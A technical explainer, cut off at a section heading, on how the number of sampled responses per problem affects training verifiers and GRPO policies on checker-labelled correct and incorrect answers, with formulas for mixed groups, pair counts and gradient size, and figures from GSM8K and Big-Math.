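# How many samples per problem are needed to train reward models and policies on correct and incorrect responses

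## Repeated sampling as a source of training data

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token at random from a probability distribution. One attempt at a question can therefore be right and another wrong. Researchers use this variability to make training data. They sample many answers to each of several thousand problems, use a program to mark each answer right or wrong, and train models on the result. The approach suits mathematics and programming, where a program can check answers against a known final answer or a set of test cases, so nobody has to grade the working by hand.

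The number of answers per problem matters because most of these training methods rely on the contrast between right and wrong answers. With too few attempts, a hard problem yields only wrong answers and an easy one only right answers, so there is no contrast. More attempts take more computing time, and on a problem the model nearly always solves, they mostly add more right answers.

### One problem, eight responses

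*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school word problems with known answers. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally, so each person gets 6 of the 96 cookies.

Suppose a model attempts this problem eight times. Three attempts give the correct answer, 6. The other five give 3 (the model took a batch to be one dozen), 4.5 (it added four and two to get six dozen), 1.5 (it counted only one batch), 96 (it never divided) and 8 (it divided incorrectly).

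Each complete attempt is a *response*, also called a sample, completion, solution or rollout. The model that produces the responses is the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning. The *checker* is the automatic test that labels a response correct or incorrect, here by comparing its last number with 6. These eight responses form a *mixed group* because some are correct and some are incorrect. If all eight had the same label, the group would be *unanimous*.

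The *pass rate*, p, is the probability that one response from a given policy to a given problem is correct. Three correct responses out of eight give an estimate of 0.375, but the estimate is rough. A policy with a true pass rate of 0.2 gets exactly three of eight correct about 15% of the time, and one with a true pass rate of 0.6 does so about 12% of the time.

"Correct" means only that the final answer matches the answer key. Cobbe and colleagues warn that some responses reach the right number by flawed reasoning. In the cookie problem, for example, a response that just adds the 4 and the 2 also gets 6 and is marked correct. Errors in the answer key can cause correct responses to be marked incorrect. Cobbe and colleagues estimate that fewer than 2% of GSM8K problems contain serious errors. In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) report that one model, given 10,000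 responses per problem, solved all but one of the GSM8K problems in their sample, and that the answer key was wrong for the remaining problem.

A checker works only on problems with known answers. A *reward model* is a trained model that scores a response without seeing the known answer, and a *verifier* is a reward model whose score predicts whether the response is correct. Verifiers are usually used for *best-of-n*, which means sampling n responses to a new problem and returning the one with the highest score.

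Best-of-n can succeed only if a correct response is there to find. Brown and colleagues call the share of problems with at least one correct response *coverage*; programmers' benchmarks call the same quantity pass@k, for k responses per problem. If N responses to a problem include c correct ones, the chance that a random k of them contain at least one correct response is

pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k),

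where C(a, b) counts the ways to choose b things from a. Coverage is the average of this over all problems. For the cookies, N is 8 and c is 3, so pass@1 is 0.375, pass@2 is 1 − 10/28 = 0.64, and pass@4 is 1 − 5/70 = 0.93. From k = 6 upwards it is 1, because there are only five incorrect responses to draw.

### What the labelled responses can train

A verifier can learn from all eight responses. Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a language model to read a problem and a response and output the probability that the response is correct. For the cookie problem, the three correct responses have a target of 1 and the five incorrect ones have a target of 0. The verifier needs incorrect responses because if it were trained only on correct ones, it could score perfectly in training by approving everything. But the training objective doesn't require the correct and incorrect responses to belong to the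 same problem.

Training on pairs requires both correct and incorrect responses to the same problem. If three of eight responses are correct, each can be paired with each of the five incorrect ones, which makes 15 pairs. With c correct responses out of n, there are c × (n − c) pairs, so a group of eight gives seven pairs if one response is correct, 16 if four are, and none if all are correct or all are incorrect. *V-STaR* (Hosseini, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) trained verifiers on such pairs with direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that raises a model's probability of the preferred text relative to that of the rejected text. The loss for one pair is −log σ(s⁺ − s⁻), where σ is the logistic function and s⁺ and s⁻ are the scores of the correct and incorrect responses. Each score is a constant times the logarithm of the ratio of the response's probability under the model being trained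 to its probability under a frozen reference model. The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so anything that adds equally to both, such as the problem appearing easy, cancels out.

V-STaR scored 4 to 17 percentage points higher than earlier methods on mathematics and coding tests. Training on incorrect responses does not account for all of its gain over imitation-only methods, because V-STaR's verifier chose among 64 responses at test time, while the imitation-only models had one attempt.

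The simplest way to use the samples is imitation. If three of eight responses are correct, the trainer discards the other five and fine-tunes the policy to reproduce the three correct ones. Imitation doesn't need incorrect responses, so a problem whose eight responses are all correct provides eight training examples. It can't use a problem that has no correct responses.

### Reinforcement learning on the whole group

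Reinforcement learning uses all eight responses to train the policy itself. It makes the better responses more probable and the worse ones less so. A widely used algorithm for this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Earlier methods trained a second network to predict how much reward to expect on a problem. GRPO, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) explains, removes that network and compares each response with the others in its group. The result of the comparison is the *advantage*:

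advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

With a reward of 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, the cookie group has a mean of 0.375 and a standard deviation of √(0.375 × 0.625) = 0.484. Each of the three correct responses gets an advantage of (1 − 0.375)/0.484 = +1.29, and each of the five incorrect ones gets (0 − 0.375)/0.484 = −0.77. The eight advantages sum to zero. If only one of the eight responses were correct, it would get +2.65 and the other seven would get −0.38 each, so a rare correct response has a large effect on the policy.

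Dividing by the standard deviation is open to question because it gives extra weight to questions whose responses are nearly all correct or nearly all incorrect. Without the division, the advantages in the cookie group would be +0.625 and −0.375. Dividing by 0.484 roughly doubles them, while in a group with one correct response, dividing by 0.331 roughly triples the advantages. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), by Nathan Lambert, lists this extra weight among the biases of GRPO. Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the manual of a popular training library, mentions the same concern and gives a setting that turns the division off.

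When all eight responses are correct or all eight are incorrect, every reward equals the mean, so every numerator is zero. The standard deviation is also zero, so the formula gives 0/0. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) follows the standard implementations, which set the advantage to zero in that case; adding a tiny constant to the divisor has the same effect. *ExTra* (2026) proves that the part of the training objective that depends on reward then has no gradient, whatever the policy's parameters. If the trainer also uses a KL penalty, a term that holds the policy close to an earlier version of itself, only that penalty still updates the policy. GRPO therefore needs both correct and incorrect responses to the same problem to learn from the reward, which is why some later methods discard or replace unanimous groups.

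A method that needs incorrect responses may still gain little from them. *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* (Xiong, Yao and colleagues, 2025) compared imitation of correct responses with GRPO, using four responses per problem for both. On three mathematics benchmarks, the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Math averaged 52.3% after imitation and 56.3% after GRPO. Most of that gap had little to do with incorrect responses, since imitation reached 56.1% once it had two stabilising devices that GRPO already used. On a smaller Llama model, the improved imitation method scored 27.6% and GRPO 28.4%.

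Imitation also improved the policy faster at first, but the variety of the policy's responses then shrank quickly, and GRPO overtook imitation. This loss of variety matters if sampling continues, because a policy that repeats itself produces fewer groups with both correct and incorrect responses.

The same experiments suggest that a zero advantage can help. Reinforce, an older algorithm, rewarded a correct response with +1 and an incorrect one with −1, without subtracting the group mean. When all four responses were wrong, it therefore pushed the policy away from all of them. It averaged 53.9% on the Qwen model. Xiong and colleagues attribute most of GRPO's lead over Reinforce to GRPO ignoring groups in which every response is wrong. They found that dividing by the standard deviation made little difference.

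### Why researchers call it rejection sampling

Papers usually call the imitation method *rejection sampling fine-tuning*. Lambert traces the name to computational statistics, where rejection sampling uses a proposal distribution P, which is easy to sample from, to draw from a target distribution Q, which is hard to sample from. The statistician picks a constant M such that Q(y) is never larger than M × P(y), then draws y from P and a random number u between 0 and 1. If u ≤ Q(y) / (M × P(y)), the statistician keeps y, and otherwise rejects it and tries again. The kept samples follow Q exactly, and each takes M draws on average.

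Language-model researchers tend to use "rejection sampling" more loosely. Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) note in *Statistical Rejection Sampling Improves Preference Optimization* that work on learning from human feedback mostly uses the term for sampling a batch of responses, scoring them with a reward model and keeping the best one or few. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports the same usage. Responses are kept by score rather than by a random draw, so the outcome depends on the batch size, and the best of 64 responses will usually score higher than the best of four. In the statistical method, more draws only produce more samples from the same target distribution.

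Liu and colleagues restore the random step. Their target favours high-reward responses without excluding the rest. They keep a response with reward r with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is the highest reward available and β sets how far to trust the reward model. At β = 0.5, their usual setting, and with the checker's 1 and 0 as rewards, they would keep every correct cookie response and each incorrect one with a 14% chance. As β approaches zero, only the top-scoring responses remain, as in the looser practice. A small β can require a very large number of samples for each response kept. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* gives an example with β at 0.1 and a gap of 1 between typical and best reward, where fewer than one in 20,000 responses are kept.

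When a checker replaces the reward model, the two meanings of rejection sampling are nearly the same. *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL* (Yao, Hao and colleagues, 2025) targets the policy's own distribution of reasoning, given that the final answer is correct. The constant M can then be 1/p, where p is the pass rate, and the chance of keeping a response equals the chance that its reasoning leads to the right answer. Once the reasoning is written, that chance is practically 1 or 0. Keeping all the correct responses and discarding the rest is therefore rejection sampling in the statistician's sense too. It takes 1/p responses on average to keep one, or 2.7 for the cookie problem and 100 for a problem with a pass rate of 0.01.

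Rejection sampling in statistics continues until enough samples have been accepted, whereas the usual training recipe draws a fixed number of samples, n, for each problem. If n is 8, a problem that the policy solves seven times supplies seven examples, while one that it solves once supplies only one. Yao and colleagues object that a fixed n therefore tilts the training data towards easy problems.

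### Balance within a problem and balance over a dataset

Researchers often describe a set of labelled responses by its *class balance*, the proportion of correct to incorrect. The figure can refer to the responses to one problem or to the whole dataset, and the two can come apart completely. Take 100 problems with eight responses each:

| How often the policy solves the problems | Correct : incorrect | Mixed groups | Correct–incorrect pairs |
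|---|---|---|---|
| 50 problems always, 50 never | 400 : 400 | 0 | 0 |
| Every problem 4 times in 8 | 400 : 400 | 100 | 1,600 |
| Every problem once in 8 | 100 : 700 | 100 | 700 |

A dataset like the one in the top row is nearly useless for training, despite its even balance of correct and incorrect responses, because all the responses to a given problem have the same label. GRPO's advantages are all zero, and DPO has no pairs to train on. Imitation has 400 examples, but all are for problems the policy already solves. A verifier can reach perfect training accuracy by recognising the easy problems without reading the responses, and a verifier that did this would not help choose among eight answers to the same problem. In the bottom row, every problem has both correct and incorrect responses to compare, even though only one response in eight is correct.

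The average pass rate does not show the difference either, since it is 50% in both of the first two rows. For reinforcement learning, *SCOPE-RL* uses a more informative measure, the fraction of problems whose rewards vary within the group. When rewards are 1 or 0, this is exactly the share of mixed groups.

That share depends on n as well as on the policy, because more sampling often solves problems that had no correct response at first. Brown and colleagues sampled a small Llama model on 128 problems from MATH, a harder collection than GSM8K. With 100 responses per problem, 82.9% of the problems had at least one correct response, and with 10,000, 98.4% did. About nine in ten of the problems still unsolved after 100 responses were therefore solved within 10,000.

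## The chance of getting both kinds of response, computed for 215,608 problems

For a single problem, the effect of n takes only a line of probability to work out. Suppose the policy's pass rate on the problem is p and its responses are independent, so that one correct response makes the next neither more nor less likely to be correct. Then all n responses are correct with probability pⁿ, and all are incorrect with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Every other outcome is a mixed group, so

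chance of a mixed group = 1 − pⁿ − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the cookie problem's true pass rate were 3/8, a group of eight responses would be mixed 97.6% of the time. At a pass rate of 0.01, it would be mixed only 7.7% of the time. The chance of a mixed group is the same at pass rates p and 1 − p, so a problem with a pass rate of 0.99 needs as many responses as one with a pass rate of 0.01.

A trainer can also keep sampling until both kinds have turned up, as the algorithm Reinforce-Ada does. Xu and Ding (2025), in *Single-stream Policy Optimization*, derive the average number of draws this takes. With probability p the first response is correct, and the trainer then waits for an incorrect one, which takes 1/(1 − p) further draws on average. With probability 1 − p the first response is incorrect, and the wait for a correct one averages 1/p. Together that makes

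p × (1 + 1/(1 − p)) + (1 − p) × (1 + 1/p) = 1/(p(1 − p)) − 1.

| Pass rate | Mixed at n = 8 | Mixed at n = 64 | n for a 95% chance of a mixed group | Average draws until both kinds appear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 99% | 100% | 6 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 99.9% | 29 | 10.1 |
| 0.05 | 34% | 96% | 59 | 20.1 |
| 0.01 | 8% | 47% | 299 | 100 |

The averages in the last column are a poor guide to choosing a fixed n. At a pass rate of 0.01, a trainer who draws 100 responses has a 37% chance of finding no correct one. A 95% chance of finding at least one requires about three times the average number of responses, because for small p the quantity (1 − p)ⁿ is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 0.05 when pn reaches 3.

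*Knapsack RL* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) gives a shortcut for the fourth column. For a target chance α, it sets n to about ln(1 − α) / ln(max(p, 1 − p)). The shortcut ignores the less likely of the two unanimous outcomes. This makes little difference at p = 0.1, but at p = 0.5 the two are equally likely, and the shortcut gives five responses where six are needed. Li and colleagues also compared the theory with data, sampling 256 responses to each of 1,000 mathematics problems from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. They concluded that the usual eight responses are enough only for problems with pass rates between 0.1 and 0.9. Even that range is generous, since 43% of groups of eight are unanimous at either limit. The comparison also leaves out the problems whose 256 responses all had the same label.

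### Quotas and pairs

Some training sets need several correct and several incorrect responses to each problem. Each correct response takes 1/p draws on average, where p is the pass rate, so eight of them take 80 draws at a pass rate of 0.1. The eighth incorrect response usually arrives after about nine draws, so collecting eight of each kind takes practically no more draws than collecting eight correct ones. Those 80 draws include about 72 incorrect responses, and a balanced set of eight and eight leaves 64 of them unused. Collecting eight of each kind takes about 800 draws at a pass rate of 0.01. At 0.5 it takes about 19, slightly more than the minimum of 16, because one kind usually reaches eight before the other.

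The number of draws needed to get eight correct responses averages 80, with a standard deviation of 27. A trainer who has to fix the number of draws in advance needs 129 for a 95% chance of at least eight correct responses.

For methods that train on pairs of one correct and one incorrect response, the split between the two kinds also matters. A group of n responses with k correct contains k(n − k) such pairs, and this number is largest at an even split, since k(n − k) = n²/4 − (k − n/2)². At a pass rate of p, any two responses have different labels with probability 2p(1 − p). A group contains n(n − 1)/2 pairs of responses, so on average n(n − 1)p(1 − p) of them have different labels. For eight responses, that is 14 pairs at a pass rate of 0.5, about five at 0.1 and about half a pair at 0.01.

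Going from eight responses to 16 multiplies the expected number of pairs by more than four, but this overstates the benefit of larger groups because the pairs share responses. If only one of the 16 responses is correct, it appears in all 15 pairs. If that response reached the right answer by flawed reasoning, training on any of those pairs rewards the same flaw.

### How the split sets the size of a GRPO update

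GRPO's update also compares correct responses with incorrect ones, although it doesn't build pairs. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove this for a group of any size in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. The gradient of the log-probability of response i, written sᵢ, is the direction in which to move the policy's parameters to make that response more likely. GRPO multiplies each sᵢ by the response's advantage and averages over the group.

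With k correct responses, the group mean is k/n and the standard deviation is σ = √(k(n − k))/n. Each correct response therefore has an advantage of (n − k)/(nσ), and each incorrect one has −k/(nσ). Let s̄₊ be the mean gradient of the correct responses and s̄₋ that of the incorrect ones. The k correct responses contribute k × s̄₊ × (n − k)/(nσ) to the sum, and the others contribute −(n − k) × s̄₋ × k/(nσ). Dividing by n gives

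update = k(n − k)/(n²σ) × (s̄₊ − s̄₋) = √(k(n − k))/n × (s̄₊ − s̄₋),

because k(n − k)/n² is σ². Bay and Yearick call this the group-standard-deviation identity. For the cookie group, with three correct responses in eight, the multiplier is 0.484. With one correct response it is 0.331, and with four it reaches its maximum of 0.5.

*DisCO* (2025) had already given this result for very large groups, with the multiplier √(p(1 − p)), and *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) had given it for finite groups.

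If the trainer doesn't divide by the standard deviation, as in the variant called Dr. GRPO, the multiplier becomes σ², or k(n − k)/n², which is the number of pairs divided by n². The update is then the sum of the gradient differences over all the pairs, divided by n², so this variant trains on every pair at once with equal weight.

The identity also explains the standard complaint that the division gives extra weight to nearly unanimous groups. The multiplier is largest for an even split with or without the division, but the division gives nearly unanimous groups a larger share of that maximum. A group with one correct response in eight gets 44% of an even group's multiplier without the division and 66% with it.

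The standard deviation is exactly the size of the training update when s̄₊ − s̄₋ has length one, as in a toy policy with a single parameter. In a language model, the length varies from group to group and depends on k, so Bay and Yearick go too far when they describe the two as exactly equal. When k is 1, s̄₊ is the gradient of a single response, so its peculiarities are not averaged out. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) uses this to explain why GRPO updates are noisy when successes are rare.

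If the gradients of correct and incorrect responses scatter equally around their means, with variance v, the difference s̄₊ − s̄₋ has variance v/k + v/(n − k) = vn/(k(n − k)). The update multiplies this difference by σ, so its variance is v/n for any k. Every mixed group of a given size therefore adds the same amount of noise, but the useful part of its update shrinks with σ. In a group with one correct response in eight, the useful part is two-thirds as large as in an evenly split group, while the noise is the same.

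The multiplier depends only on the counts, so GRPO gives all the correct responses in a group the same weight, including those the policy already strongly prefers to the incorrect ones. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* treats this as a defect and proposes ConSPO, which makes larger updates where the policy still separates correct from incorrect responses poorly. ConSPO averaged 44.4 on seven mathematics benchmarks, against 40.0 for GRPO.

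### A law for n

The identity describes one group with a known k. Before sampling, k is random, and the average multiplier depends on n. In a very large group, k/n is almost exactly p, so the multiplier is very close to √(p(1 − p)). The average is lower in small groups because k/n scatters around p and the curve √(x(1 − x)) is concave. Unanimous groups, where k is 0 or n, have a multiplier of zero.

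Bay and Yearick measure the loss by dividing the average multiplier at a given n by its large-group value. To a first approximation the result is 1 − 1/(8np(1 − p)). It comes from taking half the curvature of √(x(1 − x)) at p and multiplying by the variance of k/n, which is p(1 − p)/n. A trainer who accepts a shortfall of ε therefore needs

n ≈ 1/(8εp(1 − p)).

The approximation is too low for hard and easy problems, because it makes too little allowance for unanimous groups. At a 5% shortfall it gives 28 responses for a pass rate of 0.1 and 53 for 0.05. Bay and Yearick also computed the exact numbers:

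| Pass rate | n for 90% of the large-group gradient | n for 95% | n for 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 | 11 | 51 |
| 0.3 or 0.7 | 9 | 14 | 61 |
| 0.1 or 0.9 | 22 | 36 | 144 |
| 0.05 or 0.95 | 42 | 69 | 273 |

With the common choice of eight responses per problem, a problem with a pass rate of 0.5 gets 93% of the gradient it would get with a large group of responses, and a problem with a pass rate of 0.05 gets 54%.

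GRPO can learn from smaller groups of responses than the table might suggest. *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?* (2026) proves that, for any policy and any group size n of at least 2, the expected update is a positive number times the gradient of the pass rate. On average, then, even a group of two moves the policy in the direction that raises its pass rate on that problem fastest, though the step is shorter than with a larger group.

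The loss also comes from dividing by the standard deviation. Without that division, the multiplier is the number of pairs over n², and the average number of pairs is n(n − 1)p(1 − p). The expected update is then (n − 1)/n of the true gradient at every pass rate. *U-Statistics-Powered LLM Reasoning* (Gong, Ye and colleagues, 2026) states the same result. Eight responses give 87.5% of the true gradient and 20 give 95%, and a slightly higher learning rate makes up the difference. Hard problems still produce many unanimous groups, which give no update, but the occasional mixed group now makes up for them on average. The steep rise from 11 responses to 69 is therefore specific to how GRPO scales rewards.

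Nor does the law take account of cost. If a training step has a fixed budget of N responses, a larger n means fewer problems. Gong and colleagues study this trade-off for GRPO without the division, using the average of the other responses in the group as each response's baseline. The expected squared error of the gradient is

c₁n/N + c₂/N + c₃/(N(n − 1)),

where c₁ measures how much the gradient differs from problem to problem, and c₂ and c₃ come from the randomness of the responses to a single problem. The first term grows with n because the step covers fewer problems, and the last shrinks because each baseline becomes more accurate. The error is smallest at n = 1 + √(c₃/c₁).

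This rule gives one n for the whole batch, and the trainer has to estimate the ratio from a pilot sample. On GSM8K and three synthetic tasks, Gong and colleagues found that the best n differed between datasets and shifted during training. Re-estimating the best n about every 50 steps produced better policies than any fixed n they tried and modestly increased training time. Their rule is the more useful of the two for a trainer with a fixed budget, because it accounts for noise and compute as well as the length of the step.

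### The same formulas on Big-Math

How much unanimous groups matter in practice depends on how pass rates are distributed across a real set of problems. For *Big-Math*, Albalak, Phung and colleagues (2025) assembled 251,122 mathematics problems with checkable answers and sampled 64 responses to each from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small model. The pass rates were concentrated at both ends, with the model solving 36.5% of the problems less than a fifth of the time and 28.6% more than four-fifths of the time.

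Bay and Yearick took 215,608 of these problems from a processed copy of the collection. They substituted each problem's observed pass rate, k/64, for p in pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ and averaged the results across problems. As a check, they drew smaller groups from the 64 recorded responses to each problem.

| Responses per problem | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous groups, by the formula | 59% | 44% | 32% | 23% | 17% |
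| Unanimous groups, from recorded responses | 59% | 43% | 30% | – | 11.2% |

In the last column, the formula overestimates the share of unanimous groups. The model solved 4.0% of the problems in none of its 64 attempts and 7.2% in all of them, so 11.2% of the recorded groups of 64 were unanimous. The formula gives 17% because it treats k/64 as the true pass rate. For example, a problem with one correct response in 64 has a mixed recorded group, but at a pass rate of 1/64 the formula gives a group of 64 a 36.5% chance of being unanimous. Errors in the other direction don't cancel this out. The curve pⁿ + (1 − p)ⁿ bends upwards, so estimates of p that are sometimes too high and sometimes too low raise the average.

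The recorded groups are real sets of 64 responses from this policy, so 11.2% is the better forecast for a fresh set of 64. The same goes for the smaller sizes. Bay and Yearick attribute the gap of a point or two at n = 8 and n = 16 to the limited pool of 64 responses, but drawing from the pool without replacement gives an unbiased estimate, for the same reason that the pass@k formula does.

One pass over these problems with eight responses each takes 1.72 million responses, and about 740,000 of them fall in unanimous groups. Larger groups reduce that share, but each additional mixed group requires more responses. With four responses per problem, it takes about ten responses to get each mixed group. Going from four to eight gives mixed groups for another 16% of the problems and takes 25 more responses for each group gained. Going from eight to 16 adds another 13% and takes about 62 more responses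 for each. The additional responses also improve the groups that were already mixed.

A trainer can discard groups that are all correct or all incorrect and sample other problems in their place, as the algorithm DAPO does, or give each problem its own n instead of raising n for every problem. Li and colleagues gave each problem its own n. Their method estimates each problem's pass rate, p, from the previous epoch, then divides a fixed budget of responses among the problems, giving each between two and 128. It values each problem at the chance of a mixed group times p(1 − p)². The factor p(1 − p)² is a rough estimate of how much one update would raise the pass rate, and it peaks at p = 1/3. Some hard problems received 93 responses. The method raised the share of responses with a non-zero gradient by 20–40% and benchmark scores by two to four points on average. Li and colleagues estimate that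 a uniform n would have needed about twice as much computing to do as well.

### Problems with no correct response so far

Bay and Yearick call the 11.2% irreducible, meaning that these problems would give unanimous groups at every n. That would be true if their pass rates were exactly 0 or 1. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) notes that no sampler can create a gradient on a problem with p = 0. But 64 responses cannot establish that a pass rate is zero, so some of these problems might still give mixed groups at a larger n.

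They can only put a limit on it. A policy with pass rate p produces no correct response in n attempts with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for p gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

The limit is 4.6% for 64 attempts, 17% for 16, and 31% for eight. The same reasoning applies to problems the policy has always solved, so 64 correct responses out of 64 are compatible with a pass rate as low as 95.4%.

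Few of the roughly 8,600 never-solved problems in Big-Math can have pass rates close to the 4.6% limit, since a problem at that level would nearly always produce a correct response within 64 attempts. A problem with a pass rate of 0.01 goes unsolved through 64 attempts 53% of the time, and 299 responses would very probably give a mixed group. At a pass rate of 0.001, all 64 attempts fail 94% of the time, and a 95% chance of a mixed group takes about 3,000 responses. The recorded data can't be used to distinguish these two problems from each other or from a problem with a pass rate of zero.

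Brown and colleagues give a general reason to doubt that many pass rates are zero. A model that assigns some probability to every sequence of tokens will eventually write a correct response to any problem if it is sampled without limit. Their results on MATH fit this well, since most of the problems still unsolved after 100 responses were solved within 10,000. But none of the eight models in Pythia, an older family, solved any problem from a set of programming contests, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Their pass rates may not have been zero, but finding out would have taken more samples than any trainer could practically draw. A pass rate can also be exactly zero if the sampling settings exclude unlikely tokens, and an error in the answer key can bring it close to zero even when the policy solves the problem correctly.

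So the claim is wrong as stated, though some of the 11.2% will stay unanimous at any n a trainer would realistically use. The never-solved share also depends a good deal on how Albalak and colleagues built the collection. For most sources, they removed problems that neither Llama-3.1-8B nor the much larger Llama-3.1-405B had solved, because the answer key might be wrong. They exempted four sources, including the competition collections HARP and Omni-MATH, and the smaller model failed to solve nearly all the problems in those two. For the 47,010 problems they had rewritten from multiple-choice questions, they also removed those that the smaller model solved in all eight attempts. An unfiltered collection would probably have more problems that the model always or never solves. A stronger policy would solve many of the hard problems some of the time and many of the middling ones almost every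 time.

### Dependence between responses and changing pass rates

The formulas assume that responses are independent, which is true of separate responses from an unchanged policy but not of responses that share text. Some trainers save computation by branching several responses from one partly written solution, and a mistake in the shared part can then spoil all of them. In the extreme case, where eight responses are really four responses copied once each, the group is only as likely as a group of four to contain both correct and incorrect responses. At a pass rate of 0.1, that chance is 34% instead of 57%.

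Pass rates change during any successful training run, so the assumption that they are fixed fails. Li and colleagues trained a Qwen model on 256 problems per step, with eight responses to each problem. Early on, up to 95% of the groups of eight were entirely incorrect. In the middle of the run, more than 40% of the responses had a non-zero gradient. By step 1,000 that share had dropped to about 20%, largely because the policy now solved many problems every time. Pass rates measured before training, like those in Big-Math, apply only to the start of such a run.

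Bay and Yearick tested their formulas under changing pass rates by simulating 6,000 problems with starting pass rates drawn from Big-Math. At each of 150 steps, the share of unanimous groups closely matched the formula at the current pass rates, and it rose towards one as the simulated policy mastered the problems. The simulation drew responses independently, so the match confirms the arithmetic but doesn't test the assumption of independence. The simulation also gave each problem its own parameter, whereas training a language model on one problem changes its pass rates on others. The identity for the update describes only the first update after sampling, and it leaves out the KL penalty and the clipping that GRPO uses to limit later updates on the same responses.

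Xu and Ding avoid the need for groups by relying on the fact that pass rates change gradually. Their method keeps a running estimate of each problem's pass rate, giving older results less weight the more the policy has changed since. It then compares a single new response with that estimate. If the estimate is 0.1, a correct response gets +0.9 and an incorrect one gets −0.1. The method then rescales these values across the whole batch. Xu and Ding trained Qwen3-8B with this method and compared it with GRPO on five mathematics competitions, taking the most common of 32 answers to each problem. Their method scored 3.4 percentage points higher on average. The need for both correct and incorrect responses in a group therefore comes from using the group's mean as the baseline, and other baselines avoid it.

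These formulas use the checker's labels, which may be wrong. If the policy can't solve a problem but the checker accepts 1% of its incorrect responses, the apparent pass rate is 0.01, and 47% of groups of 64 contain both labels despite having nothing worth learning. In a group with one false positive, GRPO gives that response an advantage of +7.9, three times the advantage of a single correct response in a group of eight.

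## GSM8K verifiers: 100 responses per problem

In 2021 the largest GPT-3 model, with 175 billion parameters, failed most grade-school word problems even after fine-tuning on thousands of worked solutions. Cobbe and colleagues estimated from the trend across model sizes that a model would need 10¹⁶ parameters to solve 80% of them with fine-tuning alone. They instead sampled many responses to each problem and trained a verifier to choose among them.

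Their recipe for the 7,500 GSM8K training problems has three steps:

1. Fine-tune a model, the *generator*, on human-written solutions for two epochs, meaning two passes through the problems.
2. Sample 100 responses to each problem from the generator and label each one by its final answer.
3. Train the verifier on the labelled responses for one epoch.

This produces 750,000 labelled responses. A fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6% of the test problems. At that rate, the dataset would contain about 154,500 correct responses and 595,500 incorrect ones, a ratio of roughly one to four. The real ratio may have been different because the generator had already trained on these problems for two epochs, and the test figure comes from one response per problem, generated without random sampling.

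We can't tell from this average how many problems had responses that were all correct or all incorrect. If every problem had a pass rate of 0.206, practically none would, but if the generator always solved a fifth of the problems and never solved the rest, all of them would. Real pass rates are spread out between these extremes. When Brown and colleagues sampled a newer 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 128 GSM8K problems, its pass rate was above 75% on 84 of them and at most 10% on five.

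When the pass rate is between 3% and 97%, the formula for mixed groups gives at least a 95% chance that 100 responses include both correct and incorrect ones. Cobbe and colleagues' verifier can still train on the remaining groups, whose responses are all correct or all incorrect. *Heimdall* (2025), a later verifier project, excludes problems with such groups, on the grounds that they may bias a verifier toward judging responses to easy problems correct and responses to hard problems incorrect.

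### Why the generator stopped at two epochs

Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned the 6-billion-parameter generator for 100 epochs. Its accuracy with one guess per test problem rose almost throughout, but the share of problems it solved at least once in 100 guesses peaked within the first few epochs and then fell. They attribute the fall to overconfidence from seeing the same solutions many times, which leads the model to put most of its probability on a few answers and makes its 100 guesses repetitive.

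*Rethinking Fine-Tuning when Scaling Test-Time Compute* (Chen, Raventós and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the trade-off with two problems. A model that is certain of both answers but right about only one solves half the problems, however many guesses it makes. A model that gives each correct answer a 10% chance solves, on average, 10% of the problems with one guess, slightly more than half with seven, and nearly all with 100.

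They also measured the effect by fine-tuning an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 12,000 MATH problems. The model learned to answer without any reasoning.

| Epochs | Solved with 1 response | With 16 | With 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.4% | 30.0% | 65.2% |
| 2 | 5.3% | 31.4% | 64.5% |
| 3 | 6.5% | 28.7% | 54.5% |
| 4 | 7.4% | 22.9% | 44.5% |

The effect was much milder when the model learned to write out its reasoning, as the GSM8K generator did. Coverage with 64 responses rose from 51.2% after one epoch to 61.7% after three, then fell to 60.9% after five, a drop about as large as the measurement error. So two epochs is not a general rule, and stopping after one on this task would have left coverage about ten points lower than after three.

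Training a verifier therefore depends on the variety of the responses as well as their number. A verifier learns little more from a hundred near-copies of one solution than from a single response. Responses probably vary less on the training problems than on the test problems, because fine-tuning pushes the generator towards the reference solutions. With enough epochs, the generator would reproduce those solutions, leaving the verifier few mistakes to learn from.

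A generator can also be trained for variety. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model write five solutions to each programming problem, each time showing it the previous attempts and asking for a different one. They then fine-tuned the model on all five, correct or not, as if it had written each one independently. On the HumanEval+ benchmark, coverage with 100 responses rose from 85.1% to 96.0%, while accuracy with one response fell from 75.7% to 73.5%. Fine-tuning on five independently sampled solutions raised coverage by only 0.7 points, so most of the gain came from asking for different solutions.

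### The gain over fine-tuning

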